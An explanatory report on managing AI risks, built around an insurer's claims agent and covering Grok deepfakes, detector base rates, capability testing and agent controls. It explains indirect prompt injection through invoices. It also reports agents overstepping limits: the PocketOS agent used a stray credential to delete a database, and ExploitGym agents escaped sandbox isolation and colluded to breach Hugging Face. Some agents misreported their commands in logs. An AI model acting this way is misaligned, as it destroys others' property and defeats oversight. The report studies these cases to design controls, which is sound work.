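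Developers train a general-purpose model for broad skill, on text that includes tax advice, chess commentary, repair manuals and arguments about computer code. They choose the data but not the individual abilities, and they discover many of those abilities by trying out the finished model. Users then decide what to use it for. An insurer may use it to handle claims, while a fraudster who rents the same model may use it to write a false invoice.

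People can discover more of a model's abilities after release, even if its weights stay the same, by finding a better way to word a request, connecting a tool or improving the code around the model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, changes to the surrounding code alone more than doubled a model's score on programming tasks. A test of the original system would have missed most of that potential.

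Spreadsheets and programming languages never had a fixed list of uses either, but an AI model supplies more of the skill that misuse requires. It can produce a convincing false invoice for a fraudster who doesn't know what one looks like, which a spreadsheet can't do. Nobody expects a spreadsheet's maker to assess the risk of invoice fraud, but a maker can leave less of the question of misuse to users when its product supplies more of the skill.

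### When the rating follows the intended use

Many risk procedures rate a product by its intended purpose. An accurate description of a general-purpose model's purpose is too broad to rate, and a narrow one misses risks, as the Berkeley group warned NIST. The social network X gave a narrow description, with serious results.

Grok began as a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. X then built a version into its network, which gave it a much larger audience, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three yearly risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and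 controlling access, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". That rating did not account for people using X's own image generator to make new pictures, rather than uploading ones they already have.

In late December 2025, X's users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. They had two AI models classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

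The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, chance alone could move that estimate by about 20 per cent either way. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the group's definition of a sexualised image was wider and included people in swimwear.

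The case is weaker evidence for unforeseeable abilities than it may appear. xAI built the image editor on purpose, and websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, so anyone who looked for this use would have found it. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed and edginess. X's reports left out the part of the service that most needed assessing, and a procedure based on intended use made that omission easy. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation in January. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) lists the investigation's questions, including whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Requiring such an update is ordinary change control, which would have applied here without any new theory of AI.

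Fixing the problem was harder. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and a week later it said that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate Grok app and website still produced sexual images in private. Deleting a function from conventional software removes it for everyone, but X had blocked only some ways of asking for images the model could still make.

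The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent. In October Ofcom announced new restrictions on Grok and moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling because X had fixed its age checks.

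### How much an unsuccessful search is worth

An organisation that gives up rating by intended use has to look for abilities directly. If it finds one, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, either the ability is absent or the testers missed it. Suppose π is the probability, before testing, that the model has a certain ability, and *d* is the chance that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the model has it anyway is

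π(1 − *d*) ÷ [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)]

If a tester initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has an ability, and the test would reveal that ability 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. If the test would reveal it only 60 per cent of the time, the probability is still about 29 per cent.

Nobody knows *d*, which depends on the testers' skill, tools and persistence. Repeating a badly worded request a thousand times reveals little about what a better one would produce. A developer could estimate *d* by secretly teaching a copy of the model some harmless skill and counting how many test teams find it, but the estimate would apply only to skills of the kind the developer chose to hide.

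Users try far more things than testers can. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. If one person in 10 million would stumble on a particular harmful use in a given month, about eight of those users would find it, while three testers no more inventive than ordinary users would have about a 1 in 3 million chance. Skilled testers do far better than that, but any one of those eight users could post the discovery online.

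The record of a clean result therefore needs to include the model version, the tools it had and the effort spent on testing. For example, the insurer could note that two employees spent three days in June trying to make its agent, which had no web access, produce a false invoice, and failed. That entry no longer applies once the vendor adds web access.

### Forgery before and after AI

Synthetic media (images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI) added little that a determined forger with money could not already produce. People have altered photographs for as long as photography has existed. In the 1990s, a skilled person with an editing program could add a dent to a car door or put one person's head on another's body, usually after an hour or more of careful work. Impersonators imitated voices on the telephone, and film studios with the budget could replace an actor's face.

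People without editing skills can now do this, and on a much larger scale. If a skilled editor needed half an hour for each of the 1.8 million images that Conger and colleagues counted, the work would take 900,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 500 people. Grok produced the images in nine days for users who typed a sentence. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest earlier forums for such material and one that people had to seek out, held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more effort than still images, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

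Specialised sites remain easy to use too. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, tested ten of them with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

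Fraud is harder to count. The FBI's yearly report on internet crime first included a section on AI in the edition covering 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 of more than a million complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion, or about 4 per cent. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the FBI said that the AI figures might be too low. Victims can report AI only if they realise that a criminal used it, and they don't notice a good imitation. However, a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it.

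Some of these cases involve imitated voices and faces. AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, and faked videos that promote investments. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million. Companies are also targets. In February 2024, Hong Kong police said that an employee of a multinational firm, later named as the engineering company Arup, had paid out about $25 million after a video call with imitations of colleagues.

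Confidence tricks of this type are much older than AI, and so is the remedy. A firm that pays because staff recognise a caller's voice relies on an unwritten control, which assumes that a particular person is hard to imitate. Once that assumption fails, the firm can require staff to hang up and call back on a number already on file before they send any money. The call takes a few minutes and restores the protection, so this risk counts as amplified.

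With sexual images, by contrast, the person pictured is harmed without taking part in any transaction, and has no procedure they could fix to prevent it. Protection has to come from the makers of the tools, the platforms that spread the images, and the law.

### Removal, bans and labels

The main US law, the Take It Down Act, has made it a crime since 19 May 2025 to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have also had to offer a way to request removal. They have 48 hours from a valid request to take down the image and any identical copies they know of, according to the FTC (2026), the consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according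 to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

Enforcement is at an early stage. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 sites that alter photographs to make people appear nude, because the sites offered no way to request removal. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to report platforms that miss the removal deadline.

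Removal suits cases where one real photograph spreads from site to site. It works less well when anyone can generate a new picture in seconds, because a new picture is not an identical copy and the victim has to find and report it separately. A platform has 48 hours to deal with one request, and at the rate Conger and colleagues measured, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in that time.

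The EU has gone further. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the deal behind the ban covers both systems made for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The second rule suits general-purpose models because a developer cannot escape it by stating a harmless purpose.

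It is uncertain whether regulators can enforce the ban. On the morning it took effect, Mantzarlis, connecting from Germany and Italy, could still open nine of the ten most visited sites. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. A rule about what a system can do may also be too broad, since clothes shops and film-makers have uses for a system that can change the clothing in a photograph. Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok's conduct but considers the state's law unconstitutionally broad.

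Labelling is the mildest of these measures and covers the most material. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, people who publish deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people, things or events) must label them, and providers must put a machine-readable mark in whatever their systems generate. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that these duties took effect on 2 August and that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to meet them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

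Under the code, no single marking method counts as reliable enough, so most signatories will need at least two, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The usual pair is a digitally signed note in the file's metadata, which shows if anyone has tampered with it, and a watermark, which is a pattern in the content that software can detect but people cannot perceive. Plain text cannot carry metadata, and very short texts need no watermark. A claimant's two-line email could therefore carry no mark even if it came from a model that complies fully with the code.

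### The insurer looks for forged photographs

The insurer pays many small claims based on a photograph an employee has looked at. Convincing forgeries now take little effort to make, so the insurer is considering buying a detector that catches 95 per cent of forged photographs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine ones.

Suppose each of the 2 million claims a year comes with one photograph and 1 in 1,000 is a forgery. The detector finds 1,900 of the 2,000 forgeries, but it also flags 2 per cent of the 1,998,000 genuine photographs, or about 40,000. Only 4.5 per cent of the photographs it flags are forgeries. If the insurer refused every flagged claim, it would reject 21 honest customers for each forger it stopped.

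In general, if a share *r* of photographs are forgeries, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

*rc* ÷ [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The result depends heavily on *r*, which the insurer does not know.

| Share of photographs that are forgeries | Forgeries found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
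| 1 in 10,000 | 190 | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,900 | 40,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 19,000 | 39,600 | 32% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the detector as 98 per cent accurate in all three rows. When 1 item in 1,000 is forged, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for half of the flags to be right.

The detector is still useful if a flag leads to a further check rather than a refusal. The insurer might ask the claimant to show the damage on a video call, which costs perhaps $50 in employee time. Checking all 41,900 flagged claims would cost $2.1 million a year. If every check exposed the forgery and the average forged claim was for $3,000, the insurer would avoid paying $5.7 million. On these figures, the checks save more than they cost if more than about 1 photograph in 2,800 is a forgery. They also delay payment to 40,000 honest people,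 and the insurer should measure whether some groups, such as customers with old phones, wait more often than others.

A weak point in this plan is the detector's 95 per cent detection rate, which a supplier measures on images from generators it knows about. The rate may drop when a new generator comes out, and the insurer would not notice because its records don't identify the forgeries that pass. Each month, staff should make a few hundred forged claim photographs with the newest public tools and run them through the detector. Video calls will need similar tests as live imitation improves, and at some point the insurer may have to send somebody to look at the car.

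### Checking where a picture came from

Provenance checks use records of where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards, rather than judging whether the picture looks real. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. Under it, a camera or program attaches a signed record to a file, and later software can check the signature and add its own entry. The same kind of record can identify a genuine photograph or an AI-generated image, but one of these uses helps the insurer much more than the other.

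Marks on AI-generated pictures catch careless forgers. If 30 per cent of the 2,000 forgeries arrived with an intact mark, the insurer would find 600 of them with few false alarms, such as an honest claimant who used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph. The other 1,400 would look no more suspicious than before. Forgers can choose tools that add no marks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) controls the code around it. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the undressing sites sent pictures to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

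Signatures on genuine photographs help more because honest customers have a reason to keep them. Suppose 60 per cent of genuine photographs arrived with a valid camera signature and no forgeries did. The insurer could then run the detector only on unsigned pictures, which would reduce false alarms to about 16,000 and raise the share of flags that were correct to 11 per cent. If 95 per cent of genuine photographs were signed, there would be about 2,000 false alarms, and nearly half the flags would be correct.

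Many genuine photographs would currently arrive unsigned, since older phones don't sign them and many messaging apps strip metadata. The insurer can avoid this by having claimants take the photograph inside its own app, which signs the file at once. Claimants who can't use the app could visit a garage. A signature shows only that a device took the picture and that nobody has altered the file since, so a claimant may still stage the damage. Insurers have investigated staged accidents for decades, and their existing methods still apply.

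Photographic evidence is therefore an amplified risk for this insurer. The insurer can restore its protection, at some cost, by adding an app and a second check to support the employee who reviews the pictures. The person shown undressed in a fake picture generated by Grok has no equivalent remedy, because a signature proving the picture false does not undo the humiliation.

### A jump in hacking ability

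Even many skilled people can find it hard to establish what a model can do, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, described a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had caused no disaster.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a weakness in software from exploiting it, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

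The sceptics had reasonable grounds. Some had results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large difference in ability produced almost no difference in scores. The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests. Much like a search that finds nothing, a saturated test does not show whether a model can do more, because it cannot measure ability beyond its hardest question.

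The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier models, most clearly on simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. At 95 per cent confidence, ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), so this result does not prove that the older models lacked the ability entirely.

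Evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if it had been used as much. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and made four false reports. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

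Even the narrower finding matters to an organisation that runs ordinary software. Firms often put off a patch because criminals need skill and time to turn a published flaw into an attack. Epoch AI expects that if the ability to do this became widely available, firms would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. They could do so with a familiar control, by shortening their patching schedule from a month to a few days, though this would be expensive for a hospital that must test every update.

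### Novices in a laboratory

Biology raises the opposite problem, because models do well on written tests but may have little practical effect. Developers worry that a model could help someone without training to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together represent the skills involved. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

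Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

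The result is good evidence that those models do not have a large effect on people like the trial's participants. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of participants would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos, unlike text, show how to hold an instrument.

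The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (*d* = 0.36 in the terms used above). Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so success would not have shown that someone could complete a real project alone.

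None of this settles what later models can do. Models often gave participants wrong answers on one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer errors of that kind. They also expect novices to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The trial's final session was in August 2025, and developers had six months to improve their models before the results came out in February 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would require more participants or more time, because only nine of the original 153 finished the core tasks.

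## Limiting what an agent may do

An organisation can limit what a model is allowed to do even if it cannot list everything the model is able to do. The insurer's agent reads whatever claimants send, replies to them and pays them up to $5,000 without approval. These powers make the agent useful, but each also allows its mistakes to affect people outside the insurer.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong payment

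The claims agent works in the same kind of loop as the payroll firm's agent. When a claim for a broken windscreen arrives, the model generates a short plan and outputs a request to look up the policy. The surrounding code looks it up and returns the result. The policy covers glass, so the model requests the invoice. The invoice is for two windscreens, so the model revises the plan and messages the claimant for a photograph. The loop continues until the model requests a payment or passes the claim to an employee.

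Each request is only text until the code acts on it. The code acts because the insurer has delegated authority to the agent, agreeing in advance to carry out the agent's requests within certain limits. If the agent mistakenly requests a payment of $4,800 instead of $480, the insurer pays $4,800.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a claim takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, the probability that it gets all 20 right is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.905. Almost 10 per cent of claims would then contain at least one error.

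| Reliability of each step | Claims with at least one error | Number a year, out of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 364,000 |
| 99.5% | 9.5% | 191,000 |
| 99.9% | 2.0% | 39,600 |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 4,000 |

The Princeton researchers who wrote to NIST wanted 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability for critical infrastructure. Anyone who sets such a target should state whether it applies to each step or to the whole task, because an agent that meets 99.9 per cent on every step still makes an error in one in 50 claims.

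The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are not. Kelly and colleagues found that models' mistakes cluster on particular questions. If the agent's mistakes cluster on a few difficult claims, fewer claims contain an error than the calculation implies. The loop also gives the agent some chances to recover, for instance when the payment system rejects an account number. But an agent that opens the wrong customer's policy at step 2 may handle the other 18 steps perfectly and still pay the wrong person. The insurer should therefore measure errors on whole claims and use the step-by-step figure only as a rough guide.

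### Text that the agent takes as an instruction

A claimant can also cause an error on purpose. In indirect prompt injection, somebody puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if its owner had written them. For example, a claimant might write on an invoice that a manager has already approved the claim. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST's request for information on agents, explains that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate content from instructions hidden inside it. Every tool that brings in outside text gives an attacker another place to hide instructions.

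Conventional software can have a similar flaw. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer typed, the customer can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable separation, because the insurer's instructions and the claimant's invoice reach the model as one sequence of text.

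Those who filed comments with NIST agreed that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat to agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Some cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time, so they rejected relying on the model to refuse as a control. It is less clear how often criminals do this. Anthropic based its account on its own research and testing, with no observed incidents, and wrote in March that phishing and ransomware still paid better for most attackers. But an insurer has more reason to worry than most firms, because its agent regularly reads documents from people seeking money.

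A hidden instruction in an invoice can also affect the agent after the claim closes, if the agent saves it as a note and relies on the note weeks later. A filter on incoming documents would not catch it, because the filter will have cleared the invoice by then. The insurer has already decided to store only fixed fields and to delete them when a claim closes, which removes most of this danger.

### A fault over a weekend

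The insurer's 2 million claims a year come to about 228 an hour. Suppose an update on Friday evening makes the agent pay $5,000, the most it can pay on its own, on every claim, and nobody notices for 60 hours. The agent could pay out 228 × $5,000 × 60, or about $68 million. If ordinary code in the payment system capped payments at $200,000 an hour, the total would be $12 million.

The insurer can limit the loss further if reaching the cap stops all payments until an employee restarts them. In this example, the agent would reach the cap in about 11 minutes, and the loss would stop at $200,000. The loss could then approach $12 million only if a fault kept the agent's spending just below the cap all weekend.

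Conventional software has caused much larger losses in much less time. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a failure at a large American stockbroker on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the day's orders activated it. Because of an untested change in 2005, the old code no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

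Knight had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any system that could block orders. Senior staff noticed the shares piling up, but the screen they used to monitor them did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

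Knight's loss is good evidence for the view that AI risks are familiar. The software had permission to trade, and Knight relied on the code to use only a small part of that permission, as firms do with payroll programs. Knight lacked two simple controls that would each have reduced the loss, a limit that blocked orders automatically and a comparison of the orders leaving the system with those entering it. When the SEC (2013) announced its settlement with Knight, it also criticised the firm for checking that its existing controls worked without paying enough attention to how the order system might malfunction. An organisation can make the same mistake if it reviews an AI agent by going down a list of existing controls.

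An ordinary business has since had a smaller loss of the same type, with no attacker involved. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. A financial services company used an agent to reconcile its accounting ledger and let it read and change billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour, it disrupted live transactions and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, which cost about $50,000. At about $3.30 a call, a budget of $500 would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls.

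### Choosing the means

An agent chooses its own means, whereas Knight's server could send the wrong number of orders but could not look for another way to trade once somebody blocked it. Anthropic's filing gives examples of what can result. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only those that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Another agent, without access to email, passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared storage.

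These agents all stay within their technical permissions, but they pursue the user's stated goal in a way the user did not mean to authorise. The same resourcefulness makes agents useful. The insurer's $5,000 limit has a similar gap. If it applies to each payment, an agent with a valid claim for $12,000 can settle it in three payments of $4,000. The agent need not be trying to evade supervision. Its goal is to settle valid claims, and three small payments do that sooner than waiting for approval. Once someone has thought of this gap, the insurer can close it by applying the limit to the whole claim.

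An agent can also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into a login problem during routine work. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found a credential for the firm's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage volume containing the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A careless employee could have done the same with that credential, but a conventional program would not have searched for one.

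### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents can also cooperate, sometimes when their owners have tried to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The testers designed most of the setup as if each agent were alone. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open connection to the internet.

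Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for download. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

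The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the automatic scorer to reject such answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

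The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which OpenAI had assumed would keep them apart, but all the sandboxes used one internal service for installing software that was not built to hide one user's activity from another. The service also had its own internet connection, so blocking the sandboxes' direct access was not enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the sandbox, but that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service.

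The records were also less dependable than they looked. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small trials, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents' written reasoning concerned fooling the scorer, and the researchers rarely saw signs that the agents intended to deceive people. A firm that relies on an agent's log to find out what it did could be misled whatever the agent's motive.

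People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, along with some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn of its significance. They had the shared service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, as soon as testing resumed. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

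That estimate comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their findings on the scale of the cooperation are better supported, because they had the actual messages.

The incident says less about the agents that businesses use. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and it later found that the instructions and surrounding code of its public product cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Still, Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins to real systems by models in testing, so the problem is not peculiar to one company. (California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.)

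Like AI agents, employees choose their own methods, find gaps in controls and sometimes conspire. Firms have long dealt with this by dividing duties, so that the person who prepares a payment cannot approve it. Managers who see AI as a familiar risk can draw on this useful comparison, but agents lack some of what keeps employees honest, because they have no salary or reputation to lose. A conspiracy of 700 employees would also be hard to assemble, because each new member might report it. Of 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

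Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, which weakens any division of duties between them. If one agent checks another's payments and each misses 5 per cent of errors, 0.25 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, but 5 per cent do when they miss the same errors.

Cooperation between agents is at most an amplified risk for the insurer, because the insurer can remove the shared services its agents do not need and have people or ordinary code do the checking. Developers that test thousands of highly capable agents together should treat it as a new risk for now. OpenAI has since built stricter isolation and now requires its reasoning monitors on tests like this one, but nobody has yet shown that these fixes will work against the next generation of models.

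### Six limits and how they fail

Security staff can't tell which agent made a payment if all 20 regional copies share one account. If each copy has its own identity and credentials, they can trace an action to one agent and shut it down without stopping the rest. The insurer must then issue, renew and cancel 20 sets of credentials. The arrangement fails when an agent picks up someone else's credentials, as the one at PocketOS did. Anthropic also lists handing work from one agent to another as an unsolved problem, since the second agent might need some of the first one's permissions but should rarely get all of them.

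Under least privilege, the insurer could let the agent send money only to the bank account already recorded on the policy. This would block most hidden instructions to pay a stranger. If 3 per cent of claimants want the money sent elsewhere, staff must handle 60,000 requests a year, which at five minutes each is work for about three people. Permissions also tend to grow, because employees ask for more access when an agent gets stuck and seldom ask for it to be removed. Narrow permissions also do not prevent harm from a combination of permitted steps, as the salaries example shows.

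Many firms write their limits into the agent's instructions, which costs almost nothing but is unreliable. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) says the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one contained so much text that the agent lost the instruction.

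Code outside the model, such as the payment system's $5,000 limit, cannot lose an instruction in this way. However, somebody has to state the rule exactly. That is easy for amounts and account numbers, but nobody has managed it for false promises in letters. Such code fails when its author left a gap in the rule, as with the three payments of $4,000, or when the enforcing software has a flaw, as OpenAI's shared service did.

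Some mistakes will get through, but making actions reversible can let staff undo them. If the insurer held each payment for 24 hours, then after the faulty weekend staff could cancel the last day's payments, about $27 million of the $68 million. Holding payments until the end of the next working day would let them cancel everything, but honest customers would wait up to three days for their money. Some actions, such as sending a letter, cannot be reversed. Reversal also depends on keeping the means of recovery out of the agent's reach. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), PocketOS stored its backups with the original data, so one command deleted both, and the company needed its cloud provider's help to recover the data.

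A spending cap can be set without predicting what might go wrong, so of the six it offers the most benefit for the effort, but it has to leave room for busy days. If the agent's average payment is $600, it normally pays about $137,000 an hour, so a cap of $200,000 an hour leaves $63,000 an hour for extra claims. If a hailstorm brought 40,000 claims averaging $2,000 each, paying them out of that spare amount would take more than seven weeks. Somebody therefore needs the power to raise the cap, and may raise it during a fault that looks like a busy day. A cap also misses any fault that keeps spending at its usual level. An agent that paid the normal amount to the wrong people would send out about $8 million in 60 hours without reaching the cap.

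### Approval by habit

Human approval is the limit that weakens most easily with overuse, though it looks like the safest. If employees spent ten seconds approving each of the 20 steps on every claim, the work would take about 111,000 hours a year, which is more than 65 people working full-time. At 99.5 per cent reliability, 199 of every 200 requests would be fine. People who see almost nothing but good requests start to approve them without checking, a problem that Anthropic's filing calls "consent fatigue".

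Companies such as Docusign and ServiceNow told NIST that the need for human approval should depend on the stakes, much as bank supervisors expect closer checks on riskier models. The insurer might ask employees to approve only payments above $2,000. If those make up a tenth of all claims, six people can spend three minutes on each, which is enough time to look at the invoice. Smaller payments would still go out without an employee's approval, so a fraudster who learns the threshold could avoid review by claiming $1,900.

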